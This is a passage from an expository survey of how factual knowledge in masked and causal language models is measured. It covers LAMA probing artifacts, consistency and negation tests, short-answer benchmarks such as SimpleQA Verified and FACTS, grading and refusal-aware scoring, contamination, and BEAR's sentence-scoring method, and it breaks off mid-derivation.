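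Two simple programs answered some LAMA items correctly without using a language model. One always gives the most common answer in the training facts, and it scored 17.3%. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, learns which words in a subject's name tend to go with which answers. It scored 24.6% overall and did far better on some relations. For example, it got 59.6% of the "member of" items right after learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

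Zhong and colleagues next fitted prompts to a network that had BERT's structure but random weights. It had never processed any text, so any correct answer had to come from the fitting. AutoPrompt got nothing right with this network. OptiPrompt got some answers right, mostly by steering the network towards the most common answer, although some of its correct answers were less common. When they randomised only BERT's input vectors and kept the other weights, both methods got some facts right.

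These methods can also exploit word associations that the real BERT has learned. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made BERT-base give the most common training answer on more than 95% of the LAMA items. The prompt for the position a person held, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [Y]", produced "bishop" every time. Shin and colleagues had barred answer words from the prompts, but a word like "consecrated" has the same effect as including one.

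Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA in two. An item counted as easy if the naive Bayes program got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random input vectors did so after training on the known facts. All other items counted as hard. The table gives BERT-base's P@1 on each part:

| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten template | 41.5 | 24.3 |
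| Best single searched prompt | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt beats the templates by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence that it retrieves facts BERT had stored.

These results undermine the argument that a probing score is a lower bound on what a model knows. A fitted prompt gets some answers right by drawing on the training facts, so OptiPrompt's 48.6% on the whole test could be higher than the share of facts BERT-base has stored. It could also be lower, since a better prompt might retrieve more. The score on the hard facts is a more cautious estimate, but Zhong and colleagues warn that some of these facts may also be predictable from the training facts in ways their three programs missed.

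### Asking the same thing in other words

If a model has stored a fact, its answer should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. For each fact, it measured the share of template pairs for which the model gave the same answer. If a relation has four templates and the model answers "Paris" to three of them and "Lyon" to the fourth, three of the six pairs agree, or 50%.

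They report results for 31 relations in which each subject has one right answer, and let the models choose only from a list of possible objects:

| Model (%) | Right with LAMA's template | Right with at least one template | Right with every template | Pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer every time | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 100 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
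| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 |

BERT-large gets between 29.5% and 65.7% of these facts right, depending on how strict the standard is. Neither figure reliably measures how many facts the model has stored. The loose standard gives a model eight or nine attempts per fact on average, so some successes will be luck. A model can score well under the strict standard by always giving the same answer, which is why a rule that ignores the subject beats RoBERTa-large on it.

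Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base further, with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same fact in different wordings. Training on three relations raised agreement on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts the model got right with every template from 27.3% to 33.2%. They continued ordinary masked training on the same sentences throughout. Without it, agreement rose to 80.8% but accuracy with LAMA's template fell to 16.9%, so a model can become more consistent while getting fewer facts right.

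Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, tested BERT-large on the languages that people speak. It scored 3.9% with one template and 65.4% with another that means the same. The name used for the subject can also change the answer, as when BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". One remedy is to test many wordings. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote five templates per relation and had GPT-4 paraphrase them, which gave 100 per relation after human checks. They draw one wording at random for each fact, compute the accuracy, repeat this 50,000 times, and report the average and how much the accuracy varies. With these more varied wordings and no list of candidates, BERT-large's answers agreed for only 17% of pairs.

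The opposite test changes a sentence's meaning and checks whether the answer changes too. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT-large answered "fly" to both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____". For T-REx relations in which many subjects share an object, its top answer stayed the same for 45% of the facts. It did better on capitals, completing "The capital of [X] is not ____" with sensible words such as "listed" and "known". People rarely write down where somebody did not die, so BERT has had little text from which to learn how to complete such sentences. The results suggest that BERT often relies on which words tend to occur together, but they don't show that it lacks the original facts.

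Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. The model gave Moscow as the birthplace of the writer Anatoly Alexine, but switched to Kiev when the sentence began with "Kiev?". On the same group of T-REx relations, accuracy fell by 22.1 points when the added word was a random object from the test, 48.3 when it was the right answer for some other subject, and 59.9 when it was a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly. The last version is a harsh test because it targets the model's weakest point for each fact, but a person who knew the answer would ignore the extra word.

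LAMA does not let a model decline to answer, so blind guesses look the same as informed answers. Kassner and Schütze found no single probability threshold that separates valid answers from invalid ones. Youssef and colleagues list two partial remedies. Testers can count only predictions above a confidence threshold, or compare the probability of the correct object under the true relation with its probability under a false one, which reveals answers based only on an association with the subject.

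### Right answers that count as wrong

When a fact has several right answers, Petroni and colleagues removed the other right answers from the ranking, but this helps only if the test's records include them. In an example from Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large named Greece, Turkey and Kosovo in response to three wordings of a prompt for a country that borders Albania. Greece and Kosovo border Albania, but the recorded answer was Serbia.

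Zhao and colleagues searched T-REx for answers that LAMA-UHN left out, and added alternative names from Wikidata, so "UK" and "Britain" both count as John Lennon's birthplace. This raised the number of facts from 27,106 to 34,048 for the same 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

Awkward templates cause other errors. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[X] is [Y] citizen", and BERT-large scored exactly 0% with it. As with LAMA's religions, the sentence needs an adjective ("Norwegian"), but the recorded answers are nouns ("Norway"). BERT-base's answer of "Wales" for Snowdon is a similar case, since Snowdon is in Wales but the expected answer is a continent. Cao and colleagues found that BERT-large gave an answer of the right type 68% of the time on LAMA and RoBERTa-large only 51%, which may account for part of RoBERTa's lower score. Restricting the model to a list of candidates prevents answers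 of the wrong type but makes the right answer easier to guess. Templates also tend to be stiffer than the sentences in a model's training data.

A single-token test also leaves out facts with longer answers, so a model gets no credit for knowing them. A model may do badly on a rare subject such as Umber Island because hardly any text outside an encyclopedia mentions it. Wiland and colleagues argue that testing on such subjects favours models trained mainly on Wikipedia, and in their own test they prefer subjects that have Wikipedia pages in several languages. Elazar and colleagues suspect that training mainly on Wikipedia is why BERT beats RoBERTa, which learned from a much broader mix of text.

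### Which problems come from masking

Only the single-token limit comes from masking, specifically from giving the model one blank to fill. Answer skew, revealing names, rare subjects and missing answers all come from the choice of facts, so they affect any model tested on the same items. Wording also matters for causal models. In tests by Cao and colleagues (2022), GPT2-xl, a causal model from 2019, averaged 33.5% with the best template for each relation and 11.2% with the worst. Causal models do no better with negation. On facts about capitals, Transformer-XL gave the same top answer after "not" was added to the prompt in 88.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% for BERT-large.

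Causal models also guess from names. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT2-xl completes correctly and that researchers had used to study where such models store knowledge. They judged that 510 probably rested on hints such as the form of a name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. GPT2-xl and two Llama 2 models also gave consistent answers about people invented with a name generator, about whom they could have stored nothing. For each model, the team collected more than 8,000 cases in which a prediction fitted a known bias and ranked among the top three for at least five wordings. Agreement across wordings is therefore not proof of a stored fact in causal models either.

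Xu and colleagues' correction lowered Llama 2 7B's LAMA score with the handwritten templates from 51.9% to 48.4% and raised its WIKI-UNI score from 27.5% to 31.9%. The drop on LAMA was 3.5 points, compared with 4.7 for BERT-base, so the uncorrected test had overstated BERT-base's performance slightly more.

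## Generative question answering and what distorts its scores

Testers usually ask a causal model a question and let it reply at any length. This removes the single-token limit of masked-token probing, but it makes grading much harder.

### From question to score

To test the triple (Uganda, capital, Kampala), a tester works through five steps:

1. Write the question. A template such as "What is the capital of [X]?" covers a whole relation, though some testers collect their questions one by one.
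2. Add an instruction, such as "Give only the name of the city".
3. Add demonstrations, which are solved examples such as "What is the capital of Kenya? Nairobi". Researchers call a prompt without any examples zero-shot and a prompt with five of them five-shot.
4. Have the model write a reply, with web search and other tools switched off.
5. Compare the reply with the recorded answer.

In the fourth step, the tester chooses a decoding method, which is how the model picks its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the tester can collect several replies. Suppose a model gives "Kampala" a 40% chance and much smaller chances to other cities. Under greedy decoding it always passes, much as it would in LAMA. Calderon and colleagues instead sample eight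 replies and require more than half to be right, so the same model would fail more than four times in five.

The strictest method for the fifth step is a program that accepts only a reply identical to the recorded answer. Many testers also accept aliases, such as "USA" for the United States. Some programs pass any reply that contains the recorded answer. Most recent tests give the question, the recorded answer and the reply to a second language model, which grades the reply.

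### KAMEL

No standard procedure for testing causal models existed when Kalo and Fichtel (2022) designed *KAMEL*, a test of Wikidata facts. It covers 234 relations, compared with LAMA's 41, and has 200 test questions for each. All the facts appear in Wikipedia, so they were probably in the models' training data. Answers can be long (4.86 tokens on average) and can be numbers, and a question can have up to ten right answers. Kalo and Fichtel left out questions whose subject's name gives away the answer, such as which sport the Kenya national rugby league team plays.

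Each relation has one question template, and up to ten solved examples from the same relation precede the test question. Semicolons separate multiple answers and a percent sign marks the end, as in "What languages does Barack Obama speak? English;Indonesian%". The examples mainly teach the model this format. A program splits the model's reply at the semicolons and checks whether each part exactly matches any name that Wikidata lists for a correct answer.

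The score has to give partial credit, since a model may list some of the right answers and add wrong ones. Wikidata lists five languages for the actress Natalie Portman: English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a model replies with English, Spanish, French and Italian, three of its four answers are right, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five languages, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

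F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 = 66.7%

Kalo and Fichtel average these scores within each relation and then over the relations, as Petroni and colleagues did for LAMA.

The best of the five models was OPT-13b, an open causal model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 10.92% with one demonstration, 16.32% with five and 17.62% with ten. With the same procedure on LAMA, it scored 39.83%, 50.18% and 52.90%.

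Most of that 35-point gap comes from harder facts. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, OPT-13b scored 23.99% on KAMEL, 29 points below its LAMA score, so the additional relations account for only about six points. LAMA's single-token answers are often countries or large cities, while KAMEL's can be villages. OPT-13b scored 0% on the relation "shares border with", where most of the test questions concern small municipalities. It also scored 0% on dates of birth, where it always wrote a plausible year but was off by 59 years on average. Exact matching gives no partial credit for close answers.

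KAMEL also has the answer skew that inflates LAMA scores. OPT-13b's best relation was animal breed, at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and all the racehorses are Thoroughbreds. It scored 91.58% on continents, again because Antarctica is such a common answer. A rule that always gives the most common answer from KAMEL's training examples scores 9.7% overall, more than half of OPT-13b's score.

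### Short-answer benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have mostly replaced templates with individual questions that have a single short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 such questions, because the leading models were scoring near the maximum on older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA.

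In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, one of which asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models score almost perfectly with web search on, so the test measures stored facts only when search is off.

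*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, Google's set of 2,104 questions about things that many users want to know. Some look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Wikipedia supports every answer, and three human annotators checked each question. Half of the questions are public and half are private. The grader can also return "unknown" when it cannot determine whether a reply matches the recorded answer. It grades every reply three times, and the score is the average.

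Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The first version had 6,000 questions, which a language-model agent wrote from academic and industry sources. The headline number is a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a refusal neither adds nor subtracts anything.

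Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FACTS Parametric, the same two models scored 76.4% and 63.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score on AA-Omniscience earlier in 2026, at 33. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised version with 67, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score implies that it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

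These percentages don't estimate how many facts a model knows, because the developers picked questions that models got wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five strong open models had all missed, so those five would score close to zero on the finished test. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out hard questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The filter probably lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the Claude models somewhat, for reasons that had little to do with how much they knew.

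### Do demonstrations unlock facts?

Zhao and colleagues designed the most detailed test of how demonstrations affect scores. Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, extends LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA that leaves out facts that can be guessed from the subject's name. It has 100 wordings per relation and several names for many subjects, which together give about 6.5 million prompts. The wordings for each relation include question-and-answer templates, so even BERT has to answer some questions, by filling in a blank after the question.

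BELIEF, the test that uses these prompts, measures accuracy, agreement between a model's answers to different wordings, and overconfidence. Overconfidence is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and the share that are right.

BELIEF-ICL is the version for causal models. ICL stands for in-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt. The model receives a sentence with a marked gap and an instruction to fill it with one word, and it replies by greedy decoding. A program reduces the words to their dictionary forms, so that "guitars" matches "guitar", and accepts any reply that contains the recorded answer. BELIEF-ICL estimates the model's confidence by sampling 100 more replies to the same prompt and counting how many match the greedy one.

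They ran each model without demonstrations and with three kinds of demonstration. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| Demonstrations | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Phi3-small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| Four, from any relation | 48.2 | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Four, same relation, varied templates | 62.9 | 68.7 | 63.4 |
| Four, same relation and same template | 66.2 | 72.7 | 66.1 |

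Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have memorised many more facts than they can recall without help. The demonstrations exclude the fact being tested, so they cannot give the answer directly. But they could raise the score in at least three other ways, only some of which involve recalling a fact.

Examples in the prompt may teach a model the task. Four examples from unrelated relations contain no information about capitals, for instance, yet they raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 18 points and its share of one-word replies from 16% to 81%. Phi3-small, which had already been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning), gave one-word replies 89% of the time without examples and gained only six points from the unrelated ones. The grader accepts long replies that contain the right word, so shorter replies alone can't explain Llama3-8B's gain. Without examples, Llama3-8B probably often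 wrote something other than an answer.

Examples from the same relation added another 17 points for Llama3-8B and 14 for Phi3-small. These examples show what type of answer is expected, such as that the answer to "located in" should be a continent and not a country. Cao and colleagues had found that examples helped BERT-large on LAMA mainly by showing the answer type.

The examples in a prompt can also show which answers are common. In LAMA's continent relation, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica", so four examples drawn at random from it would have a more than 99% chance of including that answer (1 − 0.28⁴). A model that never saw Umber Island in training could then guess its continent correctly. LAMA-UHN kept the skew, and Zhao and colleagues excluded only the tested fact from the examples, not other facts with the same answer. Cao and colleagues excluded those too when they tested BERT-large,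 and its score still rose by about six points.

Some evidence instead supports the idea that demonstrations make it easier for a model to produce what it has stored. When a fact counts as found if any wording produces it, Llama3-8B finds about as many facts without demonstrations as with four. If demonstrations worked mostly by revealing common answers, they should have added facts that no wording could produce without them. However, with so many wordings per fact, some of the successes without demonstrations will be lucky guesses. About 10% of the facts that the models got right appeared only without demonstrations, so demonstrations can also interfere.

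Causal models, like masked ones, are sensitive to wording, and demonstrations also reduce this sensitivity. Without demonstrations, Llama2-7B gave matching answers to 13% of pairs of wordings, slightly below BERT-large's 17%, and its accuracy varied by 26 points depending on which wordings the researchers sampled. With four demonstrations in the same template, 42% of pairs matched and accuracy varied by three points. A zero-shot score from a single template can therefore be far from the average across templates.

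### Instruction tuning

After the main training run, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. One might expect this to help in a question-answering test, but Llama2-7B became worse in all four settings:

| Demonstrations | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9 | 29.3 |
| Four, from any relation | 48.2 | 43.3 |
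| Four, same relation, varied templates | 62.9 | 55.8 |
| Four, same relation and same template | 66.2 | 59.0 |

The larger Llama 2 models lost similar amounts. On a smaller set of five hand-written templates per relation, with four examples in the same template, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 70.8% to 64.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 77.8% to 72.3%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning erases part of a model's factual knowledge. But the facts may still be in the weights, with the tuned model producing them less often in this kind of test. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Misunderstanding the format is an unlikely cause, since both versions of Llama2-7B gave one-word replies about 93% of the time when given four examples in the same template. In the zero-shot runs, the grading may have slightly favoured the untuned model, because more than half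 of its replies were longer than one word and a longer reply has more chances to contain the right word.

The effect may also depend on the model. Without demonstrations, Llama3-8B scored 34.3% before tuning and 35.8% after it. Tuning clearly changed Llama2-7B's confidence. With four examples in the same template, the model was underconfident by nine points before tuning and overconfident by 21 after it. Tuning therefore made it repeat the same answer more consistently, including when the answer was wrong.

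This problem hardly arises in masked-token probing, because testers normally query BERT without further tuning after its original training. It is hard to avoid with causal models, because nearly all the versions people use have been tuned this way, and developers of commercial models rarely offer the untuned ones.

### Grading free text

LAMA marked some good answers wrong, such as "dogs" when the triple had "dog". This is much more common with free text, since a reply can use another name, add a comment or be less specific than the recorded answer. In KAMEL, accepting only Wikidata's main name for each answer and no aliases lowered OPT-13b's score from 17.62% to 16.08%.

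El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They gave models examples that asked for the answer alone, then graded by exact match. Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.7% on the KAMEL relations whose answers are names. The much older and smaller OPT-13b had scored twice that on the full test, so the strict grading very probably hid much of the larger model's knowledge. When asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made from, one model wrote a full sentence ending in "marble", which was marked wrong because the recorded answer is "Tuckahoe marble".

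To fix this, they restrict what the model can write. For each question, a program collects every answer that the database records for the relation and arranges the names in a tree, token by token. At each step the model can choose only a token that continues one of the names, so its answer is always a name as the database spells it. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 from 8.7% to 32.0% on KAMEL and from 32.3% to 46.0% on YAGO-QA, their own set of 19,137 questions.

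The decoding method can change the order of models as well as their scores. On KAMEL, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 8.7% with free decoding, the same as a model almost nine times its size. With restricted decoding, the smaller model scored 17.6% and the larger one 32.0%.

However, recovering answers in the wrong form explains only part of the gain. A list of possible answers also makes the question easier, as it did in the closed lists that Kassner and colleagues used for masked models. El Hamdani and colleagues checked this by replacing the short list with 3.6 million names from all relations. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 35.8% on YAGO-QA, so only 3.5 of its 13.7 points of gain remained. The 8-billion-parameter model kept more, 8.3 of 12.2 points. Restricted decoding can also change the answer itself rather than its spelling. In one of their examples, free decoding gave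 Punjabi as the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, and restricted decoding gave Hindi, the recorded answer.

Looser matching has its own problems. El Hamdani and colleagues describe an earlier test on legal questions in which Mistral-7B's F1 was 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% with rules that allowed for variations, but people had to write those rules by hand. A general measure of string similarity can favor a wrong answer. If the recorded owner of a Paris Metro station is "RATP (Regie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", the wrong answer "Paris" is closer to it than the right answer "RATP Group". BELIEF-ICL looks for the recorded answer inside the reply, so it would accept "Kampala, Entebbe or Jinja" as the capital of Uganda, though no person would count that reply as knowing the capital.

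A language model used as a grader can handle most of these cases, but not all. To find its weak points, Haas and colleagues ran OpenAI's original SimpleQA grader ten times on each reply, with a good deal of randomness, and read the replies on which its verdicts differed most. Many contained a correct answer plus extra information, an approximate number, a claim that the information does not exist, or a polite evasion. For example, one model wrote that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify three stars per minute, or 180 per hour, while the recorded answer is 200 per hour.

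They rewrote the grader's instructions so that only the direct answer counts, and gave nearly half of the numerical answers an acceptable range. For a question about UN volunteers in 2019, the grader now accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365 instead of only 8,282. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. A gain of about two points is small for a single model, but some neighbouring models in the published ranking are less than half a point apart.

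Answers can also be correct but more or less specific than the recorded one, such as "Uganda" as the birthplace of someone born in Kampala. Calderon and colleagues have their grader label these replies "partially" and leave them out of the score. These and the replies the grader cannot judge for other reasons make up less than 5% of the total. In the researchers' comparison, graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but both graders can make the same mistake, for instance when the recorded answer is wrong.

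Cheng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader for FACTS Parametric, a test on which Gemini models hold the top two places. A panel that added o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking, so the choice of grader does not seem to explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search also wrote the first version of every answer, and questions stayed in the set only if Wikipedia supported that answer. Human checks removed wrong answers but could not restore questions that the model had failed to answer, so the selection may slightly favour topics that Gemini handles well.

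### Refusals

Unlike a masked model filling a blank, a causal model can decline to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%. Claude answered 19.2% of all the questions correctly and Gemini 55.3%, but on the questions they attempted, their accuracy was almost equal, at 54.1% for Claude and 55.9% for Gemini. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Claude might have answered some of the questions it skipped correctly, and the questions a model attempts are probably easier for it.

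Haas and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues therefore report several scores. If a model attempts a of n questions and gets c right, then

accuracy = c / n

accuracy on attempted questions = c / a

F1 = 2c / (n + a)

This F1 is the harmonic mean (a kind of average that stays close to the lower value) of the two accuracies. KAMEL's F1 has the same form but measures something else, because it compares lists of answers.

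The choice of score affects the ranking. These are results from FACTS Parametric, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Declined | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 77.0 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 1.9 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 64.3 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 47.4 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 49.6 | 67.6 | 24.2 |

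GPT-5 has lower plain accuracy than o3 but does better on the other two scores, because it declined to answer more of the questions it would probably have got wrong. GPT-5 mini answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, but does slightly better on those it attempts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up facts partly because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A guess can never lower plain accuracy. Under F1, one more attempt with a probability p of being right changes the expected score from 2c / (n + a) to 2(c + p) / (n + a + 1), which is an improvement whenever p is greater than half the current F1. Claude Opus 4, with an F1 of 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, would therefore have raised its expected score with any guess that had more than a 14% chance of being right. Under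 AA-Omniscience's net score, a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct replies that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A small model can score well by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, so the rate is a poor measure of how many facts a model has stored.

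To measure stored facts, the tester can instead push every model to guess. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes on its *SimpleQA Verified* page how it began doing this on the benchmark in August 2026. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch tried nine instructions on 12 models and chose one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores now compare models on the same questions, but they also count lucky guesses, as LAMA does. Luck should matter less here than in LAMA, since a full date of birth is hard to guess.

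### Leaked questions and worked-out answers

A test of stored facts needs some overlap with the training text, because a model cannot store a fact that was never in that text. KAMEL and FACTS Parametric therefore use facts from Wikipedia. Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions whose sources were on websites that restrict how AI companies use their pages, partly because the answers to such obscure questions might appear on only a few sites.

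Overlap becomes a problem when the training text includes the test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by memorising a few thousand answers, much as AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt could pick up answers from the facts researchers fitted them to. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them.

Benchmarks usually keep some questions private in case models have learned the public ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This gave no sign that models in general had learned the public questions, but the comparison was made when v1.1 launched, and models trained later will have had more opportunity to learn them.

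A model can also reach a right answer by reasoning, without having stored it. Haas and colleagues estimate that 3.7% of their questions require some reasoning and that 7.3% take several steps. One question is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry. A model could answer it from a stored "30 years" or by subtracting one birth year from the other. In a masked-token test, BERT fills the blank in a single pass, so it cannot write out such a calculation.

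Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and how much they write affects the score. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 77%, 78% and 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly at its three highest reasoning settings. Haas and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, so models that reason first, such as o3, were compared with models that answer immediately, such as GPT-4o.

Calderon and colleagues switch reasoning off when they test whether a model has encoded a fact, so that it cannot derive the fact from others. They then ask the ordinary questions about each fact with and without reasoning. When a model had neither encoded a fact nor answered correctly without reasoning, switching reasoning on produced a right answer in up to a fifth of cases. They attribute these answers to deduction from other facts, good guesses, or encoded facts that their test had missed.

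## Scoring whole sentences to test both kinds of model

A masked model cannot readily write a reply to a question, and a causal model is at a disadvantage when the blank falls in the middle of a sentence. But both can assign probabilities to text they are given. Wiland and colleagues built their 2024 test, BEAR (Benchmark for Evaluating Associative Reasoning), on this shared ability, so the model never has to produce an answer.

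### From fact to score

For the triple (Uganda, capital, Kampala), the tester works through four steps:

1. Take a template, "The capital of [X] is [Y]", and put "Uganda" in the first slot.
2. Write one sentence for each name on the relation's fixed list of candidates.
3. Compute a log-probability for each sentence.
4. Take the sentence with the highest score as the model's choice, and compare it with the recorded answer.

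Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with four capitals. The last column turns the scores into shares, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

| Sentence | Log-probability | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

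The sentence naming Kampala scores best, so the model gets this item right. Names can appear anywhere in the sentence and have any number of tokens, whereas masked-token probing is limited to single-token names. The tester repeats the procedure with three templates per relation, calculates the share of correct items for each template, and averages the three shares. Every fact counts equally, whereas LAMA gives equal weight to every relation.

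### The score for a causal model

A causal model's score for a sentence is the sum of its next-token log-probabilities:

log p(sentence) = Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

One might expect the tester to score only the answer, since the rest of the sentence is the same for every candidate. Wiland and colleagues justify scoring the whole sentence with a short identity, in which "template" includes the subject:

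log p(answer | template) = log p(answer, template) − log p(template)

The last term is the same for all candidates, so leaving it out cannot change their order. This is correct for a causal model. When the answer comes last, the model's predictions for "The capital of Uganda is" are identical in all four sentences, and only the terms for the name and the full stop differ. The identity also holds when the answer comes first. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model predicts "Kampala" without any preceding words, and the evidence about the fact comes from the probability it later gives to "Uganda". Left-to-right models could not use the words after the blank in LAMA, but those words count toward the score in BEAR.

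### The score for a masked model

A masked model has no such sum, so BEAR uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) had applied to BERT. The tester makes one copy of the sentence per token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities of the true tokens:

PLL(sentence) = Σ log p(token i | all the other tokens)

This formula is too generous to words that the tokenizer splits. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". If only "uven" is hidden, the model can restore it easily from the pieces on either side, and the same goes for the other two. The word then costs almost nothing, however unlikely it was in that sentence. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word:

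PLL(sentence) = Σ log p(token i | all other tokens except the later pieces of its word)

The model now has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", then "uven" while seeing "so" but not "ir", and then "ir". BEAR uses this version. The correction raised the average BEAR score only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The correction stops at the end of the word, so multi-word names keep some of the old advantage. When the model predicts "Buenos", it can still use "Aires". A newer variant in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) hides either one or six consecutive tokens, starting with the one to be predicted. Hiding six would cover most names. However, the paper uses whichever setting scores better on each task, which slightly inflates the model's scores.

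Even with the correction, the result is not the log-probability of the sentence. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) also points out this limit of masked models. In a language with only two sentences, "heads heads" and "tails tails", each with a probability of 0.5, a perfect masked model predicts any hidden word with certainty from the other word. Its pseudo-log-likelihood is therefore 0 for both sentences, which corresponds to a probability of 1 each and a total of 2.

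### Whether the template still cancels

Wiland and colleagues apply their argument to both kinds of model, but it fails for the pseudo-log-likelihood. The identity requires a true joint probability of answer and template, and the masked score isn't one. The terms for the template words also differ between candidates, because the model predicts each word from a sentence that contains the candidate answer. For example, "Uganda" should be easier to predict in "The capital of ____ is Kampala" than in "The capital of ____ is Thimphu".

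A simplified case shows what this does to the ranking. Suppose that the subject and the answer are single tokens, that the model's predictions are consistent with one another, and that the template words are equally predictable whichever answer is present. The terms that differ between candidates are then the answer given the subject and the subject given the answer. By Bayes' rule, with everything conditional on the template,

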